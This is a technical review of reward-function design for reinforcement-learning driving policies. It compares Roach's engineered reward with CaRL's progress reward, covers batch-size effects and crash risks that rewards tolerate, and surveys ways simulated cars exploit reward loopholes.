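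A good potential can make credit assignment much easier. The course notes *Reward Shaping*, which credit Porteus with a similar theorem in 1975, consider a potential equal to the best return achievable from each situation. The best achievable return in the altered problem is then zero everywhere, so an action's expected reward at the next step is enough to tell whether it was a mistake. However, a designer who already knew that potential would have little need for training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, the extra reward has the same effect on learning as starting with better estimates of how good each action is.

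Progress is the usual driving term that comes closest to this form. If the potential is minus the remaining distance along the route, the car is rewarded for advancing and penalized for going back. Most designers omit the factor γ and reward each metre covered. Metres covered early then count for more than metres covered late, which gives the car some incentive to hurry. Vinitsky and colleagues' reward in Nocturne is further from the required form because it gives a car credit at every step for being near its goal.

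The terms for speed, lane position, heading, time to collision and comfort usually also change the optimal policy. Roach's reward, for instance, penalises the car for every step it spends off centre and does not offset the penalty when the car returns. If a designer turned the lane term into a potential, returning to the centre would cancel the penalty, and a policy that wandered across the lane could still be optimal. The theorem therefore helps with terms meant as hints. A designer who wants good lane keeping for its own sake needs a term that changes which policy is optimal.

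### What the extra terms cost

Designers have to weigh terms that change the optimal policy against each other, and the resulting reward can favour behaviour they didn't intend. Suppose a van has parked half in the lane and Roach has to move 2 metres sideways to pass it. The lane term then subtracts 0.5 × 2 = 1 point per step, cancelling the whole reward for driving at the right speed. If the detector classifies the van as a hazard, stopping behind it gives 1 point per step, because the desired speed there is zero. By this arithmetic, waiting gives more reward than passing until the 90-second rule ends the episode. Halving the lane weight would make passing more attractive, but would also weaken lane keeping everywhere else.

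Abouelazm and colleagues found no good guidelines for choosing such weights, and note that the best values may differ between situations. They describe an alternative that ranks the goals strictly, so that comfort matters only once safety is satisfied. This removes the weights, but someone still has to decide how much safety is enough.

Mistakes in the hand-written rules also carry over to the policy. Zhang and colleagues report that Roach slows down on motorways for cars in neighbouring lanes, because the detector used in the reward treated them as obstacles during training. It also tends to collide after right turns, where the detector's 40-degree field misses vehicles and pedestrians on the right. They suggest a better detector, or a reward that doesn't need one. Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach also has to change lanes exactly where the route-finder specifies, even if a car is in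 the way, and that it often fails to stop for that car.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that such rules limit how well a policy can perform, because the reward treats the rules' decisions as optimal. The rules do the most harm when they reward the wrong action, but the limit they set is not strict. Roach drove better than the Autopilot whose hazard detector it learned from, partly because it was also penalized for actual collisions.

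Engineered terms also tend to fit one simulator. Roach's top desired speed of 6 metres per second suited the traffic of its time, but other cars in the newer CARLA benchmark drive at up to 22 metres per second (80 km/h). Jaeger and colleagues had to set separate comfort limits for nuPlan and CARLA in their own reward. It penalises braking harder than about 4 metres per second squared in nuPlan, a limit based on human driving, and harder than 20 in CARLA, where they had no human data.

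They also trained a version for nuPlan with a reward that combined progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, weighted as in the benchmark's score. With twice as much training data, this version scored about 2.5 points higher than their standard one. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same kind of reward made performance worse. A parked car never speeds or brakes hard and rarely comes close to hitting anything, so it gets most of the reward without moving. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, which makes standing still harder to discover.

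### Requirements that need their own term

Counting crashes does not measure every goal of driving. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared for every queue, but never hits anything, gets the full three-indicator reward, so training it in more traffic will not teach it that passengers dislike being thrown forward. The same reward also does not penalise running a red light at an empty junction.

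Comfort is a strong reason to use engineered rewards, but it explains only part of their use. The most common terms, speed and lane position, mainly guide learning. Only four papers in Delavari and colleagues' list penalise jerk, and Abouelazm and colleagues name nine publications that omit comfort entirely.

Even Jaeger and colleagues, who argue for simple rewards, kept several engineered terms. At each step, the car's reward is the percentage of the route it completes, and a serious infraction ends the episode. They multiply this progress by penalty factors instead of adding separate penalties. The factor for lane position falls from 1 at the centre of the lane to 0 at the marking. They kept it because without it the car learned to drive but ignored lanes. A predicted collision within the next second halves the reward, and so does breaking all six comfort limits. Because the factors multiply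 progress, a parked car gets no reward even though it stays within the comfort limits.

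## Which reward trains the better driver in a direct comparison?

*CaRL*, the paper in which Jaeger and colleagues introduce their progress reward, has the most detailed direct test. They trained policies in CARLA with this reward and with Roach's, which compares the car's speed, position and heading with hand-written target values. Which reward produced the better driver depended on the mini-batch size used in training.

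### A reward for progress

At each time step the car receives

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅ − T

RC is the percentage of the route the car completed during that step. Each p is a soft penalty factor that equals 1 while the car obeys a particular rule and falls towards 0 when it doesn't. T is a terminal penalty that applies only when an infraction ends the episode.

Three of the factors cover lane position, predicted collisions and comfort. A fourth falls from 1 to 0 as the car's speed rises from the limit to 8 km/h above it, and a fifth is 0 on pavements and in oncoming lanes. Six events end the episode: hitting something, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and barely moving for 90 seconds. T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the other four.

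A car driving at 5 metres per second on a 1-kilometre route covers half a metre per step, which is 0.05% of the route, so it earns 0.05 points. If it is 0.4 metres off centre in a lane 3.5 metres wide, the lane factor is 0.77 and the reward falls to 0.039. If it then turns left so close to an oncoming car that the two would collide within a second, the reward halves and stays halved for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds.

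Jaeger and colleagues give three principles for this design:

- **The total is finite.** A route is worth 100 points, so no behaviour can go on collecting reward forever.
- **The reward specifies what to do, not how to do it.** No rule-based driver supplies a target speed or a target position.
- **The best return and the best test score coincide.** A car that completes its route without an infraction gets the maximum of both.

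The second principle holds only loosely, because the lane and comfort factors prescribe a way of driving. The third applies only to perfect driving. A collision ends the training episode, but in the test the car loses 40% of its score and continues driving, so reward and score can rank two imperfect policies differently.

Unlike a three-indicator reward, this one gives the car points whenever it advances, so the policy can learn long before it first reaches a destination. It has 11 conditions, so it is not especially short; Roach's reward has four running terms and five events that end the episode. It is simple in that only progress earns points, and everything else can only reduce them or stop the car from earning more.

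### Changing the batch size reversed the result

PPO divides the driving experience it has collected into mini-batches and adjusts the network once for each. Each adjustment averages over the samples in its mini-batch, so larger batches give less noisy adjustments. Large batches are practical because many simulators can fill them in parallel.

Jaeger and colleagues tested their policies on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes with 5 to 21 staged hazards each. They trained five policies for each combination of reward and batch size and tested each policy three times. The table shows the average driving score, out of 100, and the standard deviation across the five policies.

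| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Progress | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small batches, the frequent feedback in Roach's reward helped, as one would expect from the credit-assignment problem. With larger batches, policies trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes. By the end of training they had started to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer.

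Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to a local optimum, a policy that small changes make worse even though a very different policy would be much better. Under Roach's formula, standing still can be one. On an empty road, where the desired speed is 6 metres per second, a stationary car on its line receives 1 − 6/6 = 0 per step. A poorly driven car moving at 3 metres per second, 1.5 metres off the line and 0.2 radians off course, receives 1 − 0.5 − 0.75 − 0.2 = −0.45, and a collision at that speed gives −4. Perfect driving receives 1 per step, but to reach it the policy must first go through a stage of driving badly, which scores lower than standing still.

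Under the progress reward, a stationary car also receives 0, but a poorly driven one that covers 20 metres of a 1-kilometre route before crashing earns up to 2 points and loses 1 for the crash. The terminal penalty has to be small because with a large one, policies early in training would learn not to set off.

They hypothesize that larger batches smooth learning and make it more likely to get stuck. They did not test this separately, and the cause could instead be that, with batches four times as large, a training run of the same length makes a quarter as many adjustments. The policies trained on Roach's reward were still changing at the end, so they may have been learning slowly rather than permanently stuck. Even so, the progress reward did better with the larger batches, so it was clearly easier to learn from at that setting.

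### Waiting at green lights

Roach's reward has another local optimum at traffic lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car there earns a full point per step, as much as it would for perfect driving, with no risk of a collision. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly.

Jaeger and colleagues show a policy that had learned, after about 2 million samples, to stay stopped when the light turned green. It lost the speed reward for a few seconds, then earned it again when the light turned red. The progress reward gives nothing for waiting through a green light.

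Many policies trained on Roach's reward eventually stopped doing this, but they still tended to approach green lights slowly. One car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before a green light and sped up to 5 after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that the policy was improving its chances of meeting the next red light. But slowing down is also sensible if the light might change, so this is weaker evidence of an exploit than sitting through a green light.

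### How much of CaRL's lead comes from the reward?

Jaeger and colleagues then trained on 300 million samples, 30 times as many as Roach used, with mini-batches of 16,384. This took a week on eight GPUs. They compared the resulting policy, also called CaRL, with four other systems on longest6 v2:

| System | Source of its driving | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
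| CaRL | Progress reward, 300 million samples | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite, about 470,000 samples | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Roach's reward, 10 million samples | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Another engineered reward, about 2 million simulator steps | 7 | 39% |

CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach. Its lead over PlanT is no larger than the variation between training runs. PDM-Lite has an unusual advantage because it reads from the simulator which hazard is coming and how it is set up. The Think2Drive result is hard to interpret because Think2Drive's code is not public and Jaeger and colleagues had to fill in missing settings.

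The 42-point gap between CaRL and Roach looks like strong evidence for the progress reward. However, the two systems differ in much more than their rewards, and the paper's intermediate results show where the points came from:

| Version | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Roach's reward with Roach's training settings | 22 |
| Roach's reward with better settings | 34 |
| Progress reward, mini-batch of 1,024 | 38 |
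| The same, with a changed network and input | 31 |
| The same, with 300 million samples and a mini-batch of 16,384 | 64 |

Jaeger and colleagues raised Roach's score by 12 points without changing its reward. Training settings originally chosen for Atari games raised it from 22 to 33. The last point came from having the car take the average of the policy's action distribution during testing instead of the most likely action. When they kept the same reward but took only the learning rate and its schedule from the Atari settings, the score fell to 2.

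Switching to the progress reward, with the batch size that suited it, added 4 points. The standard error of that difference, estimated from the variation between runs, is about 3.4 points, so the gain could easily be chance.

Jaeger and colleagues then changed the input, which lowered the score. They gave the car a wider view and stopped drawing its route outside junctions, so that it could choose its own lane. The car hit fewer vehicles but took more wrong turns. They made the change because the wider view was important for scores above 50, which the policy reached only with much more training.

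The remaining 33 points came from more data and larger batches. The main argument for the progress reward is therefore that it allows training at this scale. That is plausible, because running many simulators in parallel requires large batches, and Roach's reward had failed with those. But Jaeger and colleagues do not report training Roach's reward on 300 million samples, so the experiment does not show how well it would have performed with the same data. The experiment also tests only one engineered reward, which is dated. Roach's desired speed never exceeds 22 km/h, a limit that a designer could raise for faster traffic without changing the rest of the formula.

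CaRL was tested in the towns where it trained, with the same seven types of hazard. Roach had also trained in those towns, so this probably doesn't explain CaRL's lead, but the scores don't measure how either would drive in a new town. Jaeger and colleagues tried only PPO, which adds up rewards over long stretches of driving. They warn that their reward may be harder to learn from with algorithms that rely more on step-by-step predictions, such as soft actor-critic (SAC).

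*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used the progress reward to train a much larger model that drives from camera images. The model first learned to imitate an expert driver, and PPO then trained it to correct its own planned path. PPO raised its score on longest6 v2 from 18 to 40 with 100 million samples and mini-batches of 4,096, but lowered it to 13 with 10 million samples and mini-batches of 256.

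This fits the finding that the progress reward needs large batches, but Shi and colleagues changed the batch size and the number of samples together, so either could be responsible. They tested only one reward. Their version that controlled the steering and pedals directly, instead of correcting a path, scored 6 points lower, which is a bigger difference than the 4 points between the two rewards in *CaRL*.

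### The same reward in nuPlan

Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL in nuPlan, on 500 million samples. On the Val14 scenes, it scored 91.3 in log replay and 90.6 in IDM traffic. The best pure imitation planner, Diffusion Planner, scored 89.6 and 82.7. The rule-based PDM-Closed scored higher than both, at 92.8 and 92.1, but took 104 milliseconds per decision, compared with 14 for CaRL.

The reward needed a substantial change to work on nuPlan. A nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, and after finishing, the car can no longer gain or lose progress reward. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies therefore drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. So they added a survival bonus of 0.4 points per step, or 60 points over a scene, and scaled the reward for completing the route down to 40 points.

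Most of the available reward in nuPlan therefore comes from not crashing. A parked car could collect all 60 points, because this version of the reward ignores collisions while the car is stopped. The policy still learned to drive, perhaps partly because each scene starts with the car moving at the human driver's speed. The nuPlan result supports this modified reward more than the original, in which only progress earned points.

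Other rewards have done at least as well on Val14. A policy trained with the additive reward that Jaeger and colleagues matched to nuPlan's score reached 93.9 in log replay and 93.1 in IDM traffic, using twice as much training data. Gigaflow, whose reward has nine individually tuned terms, scored 93.8 in IDM traffic after training on about a thousand times as many samples.

In *DriveZero*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Xiaomi EV report that their trained policy scored higher still, with 95.2 in log replay and 94.3 in IDM traffic. Their reward gives 0.5 for reaching a goal and penalises collisions and leaving the road. It also gives up to 1/110 per step for driving quality, calculated as the product of six scores for things such as comfort, speed and lane position.

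This reward breaks the rule that only progress should earn points. Over a full episode of 110 steps, a parked car could collect up to 1 point for quality, twice what it would get for reaching a goal. But the result does not show that the reward is better than CaRL's. According to the paper's settings, the policy trained on about 52 billion steps, roughly 100 times as many as the standard CaRL, and used a different network and different inputs. Val14 is also an easy test, which leaves little room for a better reward to raise the score.

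### Comparisons that change only the reward

Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (*V-Max*, 2025) ran a better-controlled test on Waymo scenes with log replay. They trained three policies with each of three rewards, keeping the network, inputs, training data and learning algorithm (SAC) the same.

- **Safety** gives −1 for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light, any of which ends the episode.
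- **Navigation** also gives 0.2 for each step in which the car makes progress and −0.6 for each step off its route.
- **Behaviour** adds 0.5 for each comfortable step, a bonus meant to encourage driving at the speed limit, and −0.6 for each step above the limit.

| Reward | Scenes with a collision | Distance covered (human driver = 100) | Comfort (out of 100) | Overall score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
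| Safety | 2.2% | 79 | 57 | 0.67 |
| Navigation | 1.8% | 165 | 50 | 0.86 |
| Behaviour | 2.5% | 200 | 35 | 0.83 |

The navigation reward gave the best overall score and the fewest collisions. Adding the behaviour terms made the cars go further but crash more often. The difference in collisions is large compared with the variation between runs. Going further is not necessarily better, since the human driver may have had a good reason to slow down or stop.

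The safety reward gives no incentive to drive, because a parked car that avoids all infractions gets the best possible return of 0. Policies trained with it still covered 79% of the human's distance, probably because replayed cars run into anyone who stops. Jaeger and colleagues give this as one reason an earlier system learned to drive with a reward that only penalised collisions and leaving the road. The other is that the system also learned by imitating human drivers. In traffic that brakes for stopped cars, the safety reward alone could easily produce a car that never moves.

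The behaviour reward gave the least comfortable ride even though it explicitly rewards comfort. Charraut and colleagues suggest that comfort was hard to learn and that the incentive to drive fast outweighed it. The weights alone do not explain this, since a comfortable step earns 0.5 while the speed bonus has a weight of only 0.3. The printed formula for the speed bonus also gives the same value to every speed below the limit, so either the formula contains a misprint or the bonus did not work as intended. The comfort measure is also flawed, since even the relaxed version that Charraut and colleagues used counted human drivers as comfortable in only 82% of scenes.

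These results agree with *CaRL* that progress is a good basis for a reward, and they show that a progress reward can also work with SAC. They are weaker evidence against engineered terms, because Charraut and colleagues tried only one set of weights for the behaviour terms. Better weights might have made the ride more comfortable without extra crashes. They also gave all their policies a path that followed the human driver's route. Jaeger and colleagues argue that such a path makes steering trivial, so the test may understate the value of terms that help a car stay in its lane.

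Neither *V-Max* nor *CaRL* tests the three-indicator reward. The rewards in *V-Max* differ from it because none gives points for arriving. Distelzweig and colleagues compare a simple reward with a more complex one, but they test how policies perform in changed traffic.

*DriveZero* includes a smaller controlled test of adding a single reward term. The baseline policy could see traffic lights but had no reward for obeying them, and it ran red lights in 3.9% of the scenes in which the human driver had obeyed the signal. The rate fell to 2.0% in a version trained with a red-light term that also ended the episode after a violation.

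The extra term nearly halved red-light violations, but it lowered the nuPlan score by 1.2 to 3.1 points on all three sets of test scenes, in both log replay and IDM traffic. He and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between training runs, so some of the loss could be due to chance. The nuPlan score does not count red-light violations, so a designer who relied on it alone would choose the policy trained without the extra term.

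## How much crash risk does a reward function accept?

Designers can also compare rewards without training anything, by calculating which behaviour earns more. Knox and colleagues did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (released in 2021, published in 2023). They reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 and studied ten of them closely, writing to the researchers to fill gaps. The ten include CARLA's original reward and the one by Toromanoff and colleagues on which Roach's is based. All ten predate today's fast simulators, so the results describe an earlier stage of the field, but the method works just as well on newer rewards.

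### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four in the table has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers use shaping, and arguably 2 more; none of the 8 studied closely discusses a guarantee |
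| Preference order | A clearly worse trip earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 fail |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crash risk than people do | 9 of 9 fail, though one is for a racing game |
| Loopholes | A trained policy earns reward through bad driving | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| Missing outcomes | Something that matters, such as passenger comfort, has no effect on the reward | No count |
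| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent drove well | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the ending conditions or the step length | 9 of 10 fail |

Knox and colleagues found four papers with no reward shaping, including *Learning to Drive in a Day*. The count depends on judgement, because they treat staying near the lane centre and avoiding lane changes as hints, while some designers would consider them goals.

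Trial and error may explain why so few loopholes turned up, since a designer who watches the trained car will notice the worst ones and adjust the reward. But a reward tuned around one algorithm and short training runs may have quite different effects in other training setups. Roach's reward, for instance, failed with larger batches.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. They used the reward functions from nine papers, leaving out a tenth because collisions appeared impossible in its task. Under seven of the nine, the car that crashes earns more reward.

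CARLA's original reward is an extreme case. It gives one point per metre and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, subtracts 0.00002 points for a total wreck, which the car regains by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a 1-kilometre route, the crashing car gets 501 points and the parked car gets none. A car that arrives safely gets 1,003, so the reward still strongly favours avoiding a crash, but almost entirely because a crashed car covers less distance.

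### The indifference point

The other two reward functions give a parked car more reward than a car that crashes. But an attempt to drive may not end in a crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how likely a crash has to be before standing still earns more than trying to drive.

Let S be the return for a successful trip, C the return for a trip that ends in a crash, and I the return for standing still. The indifference point is the crash probability q at which attempting the trip and standing still have the same expected return:

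(1 − q)S + qC = I, so q = (S − I)/(S − C)

At any lower crash probability, the reward favours driving. (Knox and colleagues state the result as the probability of success, 1 − q.)

One of their examples is a reward that Isele and colleagues used in 2018 for crossing junctions. It gives 1 for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues considered a left turn of about 20 metres that takes four seconds, with a limit of 20 seconds:

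- **Success:** 20 steps cost 0.2, so S = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- **Crash halfway:** 10 steps cost 0.1, so C = −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- **Standing still:** 100 steps cost 1, so I = −1.

The indifference point is therefore (0.8 + 1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or 16.5%. A policy that crashed in one left turn out of seven would still earn more reward than one that never turned, even though the collision penalty is ten times the arrival reward.

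Much of that tolerance comes from the small penalty per step. Without a penalty for standing still, the limit would be 0.8/10.9, or 7.3%. A larger step penalty could even make an early crash the best option, because crashing would end the penalties. The Farama Foundation forbids negative rewards in highway-env for this reason.

The other reward belongs to LeTS-Drive, a planner for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed, and it accepts a crash risk of 3.8% on a 40-metre trip. (The paper prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, but the formula gives about −2,342, and only the latter produces the published result.)

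### Comparison with human drivers

Knox and colleagues converted these limits into distances to compare them with human crash rates. Isele's reward reaches its indifference point at one crash every 0.11 kilometres, and LeTS-Drive's at one every 1.02 kilometres. The other seven rewards favour driving even when a crash is certain.

The human benchmark is an estimated crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, calculated by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. All nine rewards accept more crashes per kilometre than this benchmark. The strictest, LeTS-Drive's, accepts about 2,000 times as many.

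The comparison is rough because police reports leave out many minor bumps that a simulator counts as collisions, and the human figures include long stretches of easy road, while each simulated trip covers only a single junction or crowded space. The distances also depend on the length of the task. On a 1-kilometre trip, a 16.5% risk would mean a crash every 5.6 kilometres instead of every 0.11. These differences are far too small to explain a factor of 2,000. But the comparison uses the risk at which each reward stops favouring driving, which may be far higher than the crash rate of a policy trained on that reward.

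### Limits for recent rewards

The same method works on the three-indicator rewards of the last two years. If standing still returns 0 and a crash ends the attempt, the formula reduces to

q = goal reward / (goal reward + collision penalty)

The limits below are calculated here from the published weights and do not appear in any of the papers. The calculations ignore discounting, as Knox and colleagues do, and any reward terms not shown.

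| Reward | Goal | Collision | After a collision | Highest acceptable crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distelzweig and colleagues, simple | +1 | −0.5, and −0.1 per m/s of speed | Simulator removes the car | 67% near standstill, 40% at 10 m/s |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, complex | +1 | −3, and −0.1 per m/s of speed | Simulator removes the car | 25% near standstill, 20% at 10 m/s |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, 2026 | +1 | −1 | Depends on the simulator settings | 50% if the crash ends the trip |
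| *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation* | +0.5 | −3.5 | Simulator removes the car | 12.5% |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025 | +1 | −0.75 | Car drives on | 100% if the car still arrives after one penalty |

Distelzweig and colleagues give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The 2.0 listed for the goal among their coefficients is the radius in metres within which the car counts as having arrived, the same as Emerge Lab's default for PufferDrive. Reading it as a reward of 2 would wrongly put the limits on crash risk near standstill at 80% and 40%. Under the simple reward, the speed term makes the penalty for a collision at 5 metres per second twice that for a slow collision.

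The complex reward has other terms that can lower the limit on crash risk. The comfort term subtracts 0.05 for each violation, with up to three violations per step, so ten violations on the way to the goal would halve the value of arriving. If a trip that ended in a crash also had ten violations, the limit near standstill would fall from 25% to 12.5%.

The 2025 reward of Cornelisse and colleagues is the most lenient in the table because a crash does not end the trip. A car that crashes once and still arrives earns 0.25, more than it would by standing still. A second penalty lowers the total to −0.5. If a crash did prevent the car from arriving, driving would earn more on average than standing still only when the crash risk was below 57%. Under the 2026 weights, a car that crashes once and then arrives earns 0, the same as if it had never moved.

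The scene-perturbation paper has the strictest reward in the table. Its collision signal adds together contacts with vehicles and other objects, so hitting one of each in the same step would subtract 7 from the reward. It is also stricter than the 2025 reward about leaving the road, since a single step off the road followed by arrival gives 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. However, the researchers kept GPUDrive's other reward terms, which could raise or lower these limits.

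Progress rewards accept even more risk by this measure. Under the CARLA reward of Jaeger and colleagues, a car that crashes halfway gets 50 points for progress and loses 1, while a parked car gets 0. Under Roach's reward, driving perfectly on an empty 1-kilometre route and then crashing halfway returns about 826 points, while standing still returns −1. Neither reward has an indifference point, because driving always earns more than staying parked, even when a crash is certain.

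The survival bonus that Jaeger and colleagues added for nuPlan limits the crash risk worth taking. With the bonus, a parked car gets 60 points, a completed route gets 100 and a crash halfway gets about 50, so driving earns more than parking on average only if the crash risk is below about 80%.

Knox and colleagues point out another oddity of rewarding progress in proportion to distance. A taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would much prefer the second taxi.

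### Why trained cars crash less than this

With a limit of 50%, the trained car may still crash on fewer than half its trips. If it can arrive safely by braking or waiting, doing so earns the full goal reward when there is no discounting, and any collision penalty makes crashing worse. The size of the penalty affects the best policy only when reducing the risk of a crash also reduces the reward for arriving.

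The published crash rates fit this argument. The 2025 policy of Cornelisse and colleagues collided in 0.44% of cases on unseen scenes, although its reward accepts a risk of at least 57%. The policy from the scene-perturbation paper scored 99.8 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions on ordinary test scenes and 96.7 on harder ones, so it also stayed well below the 12.5% risk that its reward accepts.

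Gigaflow is the most extreme case. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, it drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in self-play. Distelzweig and colleagues and *Pictura* both base their rewards on Gigaflow's design and draw each agent's collision weight at random between 0 and 3. If Gigaflow used a similar range, even its most cautious agents would accept a crash risk of around 20%.

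*V-Max* compared policies that differed only in their training reward. By this measure, its safety reward accepts no crash risk, while under its navigation reward, driving 40 steps and then crashing earns a return of 7. Yet the policy trained on the navigation reward collided less often, at least in replayed traffic.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested the collision weight more directly, using a policy that takes its reward weights as input. They lowered the collision weight from 3 to 0.3, which raises the acceptable crash risk from about 20% to 46% at the policy's average speed of 9 metres per second, if only arriving and colliding count. At-fault collisions rose only from 3.7% to 4.9%.

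Other reward terms probably held the collision rate down. The policy also loses 0.1 for each step in which its time to collision is below three seconds, so the penalty for one second of close driving equals the reward for arriving. Switching off that term had almost the same effect as lowering the collision weight. The test therefore shows that a policy can be insensitive to one weight when another term penalises the same danger. A three-indicator reward has no second term of this kind.

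Crash rates also depend heavily on the other drivers. In difficult scenes, the simple-reward policy of Distelzweig and colleagues caused collisions in 0.5% of runs among copies of itself and 21.2% among replayed human drivers, with the same reward. The 21.2% rate is still below the maximum crash risk the reward accepts, but unfamiliar traffic probably explains it more than risk-taking does.

The scene-perturbation paper has similar evidence about training, but it is unreliable. With the same reward but ordinary training scenes, the paper reports a score of 85.7 for avoiding at-fault collisions in the harder test, compared with 96.7 for the full method. All six scores for this ordinary version are identical to those listed for NavFormer, a different system, so one set is probably a mistake.

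### When safety and progress conflict

The left turn across traffic shows when the weights matter. Suppose going at once takes six seconds but risks a crash after three, while waiting takes ten seconds and is safe. Without discounting, both options give the same reward on arrival, so the car should wait however small the collision penalty is.

With the usual discounting, a goal reward of 1 is worth 0.55 if the car goes at once and 0.37 if it waits, while a crash penalty of 1 after three seconds subtracts 0.74. Going at once therefore has the higher expected return whenever the crash risk is below 14%, so a policy that maximizes this reward would take up to a one-in-seven chance of a crash to save four seconds. With a goal reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 3.5, the limit falls to 3%.

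If the scene ends after nine seconds, as Waymo scenes do, a car that waits never arrives and gets no reward. With weights of +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing, this time limit raises the acceptable crash risk of going immediately from 14% to 43%. This fits what Cornelisse and colleagues saw in 2025, when cars squeezed past other cars.

Dense traffic has the same effect when no safe gap appears. Ignoring discounting, if the best gap carries a 30% chance of a crash, a car trained with weights of +1 and −1 should go, while one trained with +0.5 and −3.5 should wait. Waiting can also be risky. If replayed traffic has a 20% chance of hitting a stationary car, standing still has an expected return of −0.2 under the +1 and −1 weights, which raises the acceptable risk of going from 50% to 60%.

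Designers could raise the collision penalty, but early in training a large penalty can teach the policy not to move. Even with weights of +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing, a policy that arrives on 20% of its attempts and crashes on the rest averages −0.6, while one that stands still gets 0.

Matching human standards also requires a very large crash penalty. On 50-metre trips, about the length of a Waymo scene, the drunk teenager's rate of roughly one crash per 2,000 kilometres works out to one crash in 40,000 trips. For the reward function to accept no more risk than that, the crash penalty would have to be about 40,000 times the reward for arriving.

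Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it as the policy improves, until the penalty reflects the risk people would accept. A policy that already drives reasonably well should be less likely to respond to a larger penalty by freezing. They did not test this idea.

One proposal for choosing the final value is to measure every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 and death is the only harm considered, the trip is worth taking only when the risk of a death is below about one in 580,000. A full calculation would also have to put prices on injuries, damage and delays to other people.

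## How can a policy earn high reward and still drive badly?

A policy can earn nearly all the available reward and still drive in a way its designer would not accept. The left turn across oncoming traffic shows several ways this happens, and they need different fixes.

### Ways to get the left turn wrong

The reward may leave out something that matters. For example, the three-indicator reward does not penalize a car for cutting across an oncoming driver's path and making that driver brake hard. Longer training cannot correct this, since more considerate driving would not raise the return.

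A reward can also target the right event but measure it badly. A penalty for at-fault collisions under nuPlan-style rules, for example, may not apply when the agent turns too early and the oncoming car hits its side. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found two loopholes of this kind in Waymo's rater feedback score, which compares a planned path with up to three paths that people have rated. The score checks the plan only at three and five seconds, so a plan could cut a corner at four seconds without losing points. It also counts only the best match, so a policy can learn to aim for whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy. For training, Lu and colleagues checked the plan at every second and averaged over the rated paths, with weights the policy cannot influence.

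Some loopholes lie in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. In the 2025 experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues, cars vanished when they reached their goals, so they could arrive at any speed. A designer could fix this in the reward, by rewarding only slow arrivals, or in the simulator, by leaving the cars on the road.

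Sometimes the reward creates an incentive that nobody intended. Waiting through green lights under Roach's reward is one case, and the hurry that discounting creates is another. Suppose the car reaches a goal just past the oncoming lane in 38 steps, or 3.8 seconds, if it goes at once, and in 64 steps if it first lets the other car pass. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a goal reward of 1 is worth

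0.99³⁸ = 0.68 for going at once, and 0.99⁶⁴ = 0.53 for waiting

Waiting therefore reduces the reward by 23%. If the designer penalized making another driver brake, and the braking came two seconds into the turn, the penalty would have to exceed 0.19 for waiting to become the better choice.

The size of this incentive depends on the step rate and the discount factor, which look like purely technical settings. With the same discount factor but five steps a second instead of ten, waiting reduces the discounted reward by 12%. With ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.999, the reduction is about 3%.

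Finally, several behaviours can earn the same return. Without discounting, a car that arrives safely and in time earns a return of 1 whether it turns smoothly or jerkily, and whether it goes at once or waits. The reward doesn't distinguish between these behaviours, so which one the policy learns depends on accidents of training, such as the network's random starting values.

Such ties can be common. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) graded 800 candidate plans from one planner in each of 450 difficult scenes, using the PDM score, which the NAVSIM benchmark gives to four-second driving plans. In 274 scenes, plans that wobbled by different amounts tied for the top score, with an average of about 147 plans per tie. Peak sideways acceleration among the tied plans ranged from about 1 metre per second squared, a gentle curve, to 6.3, a violent swerve.

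### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

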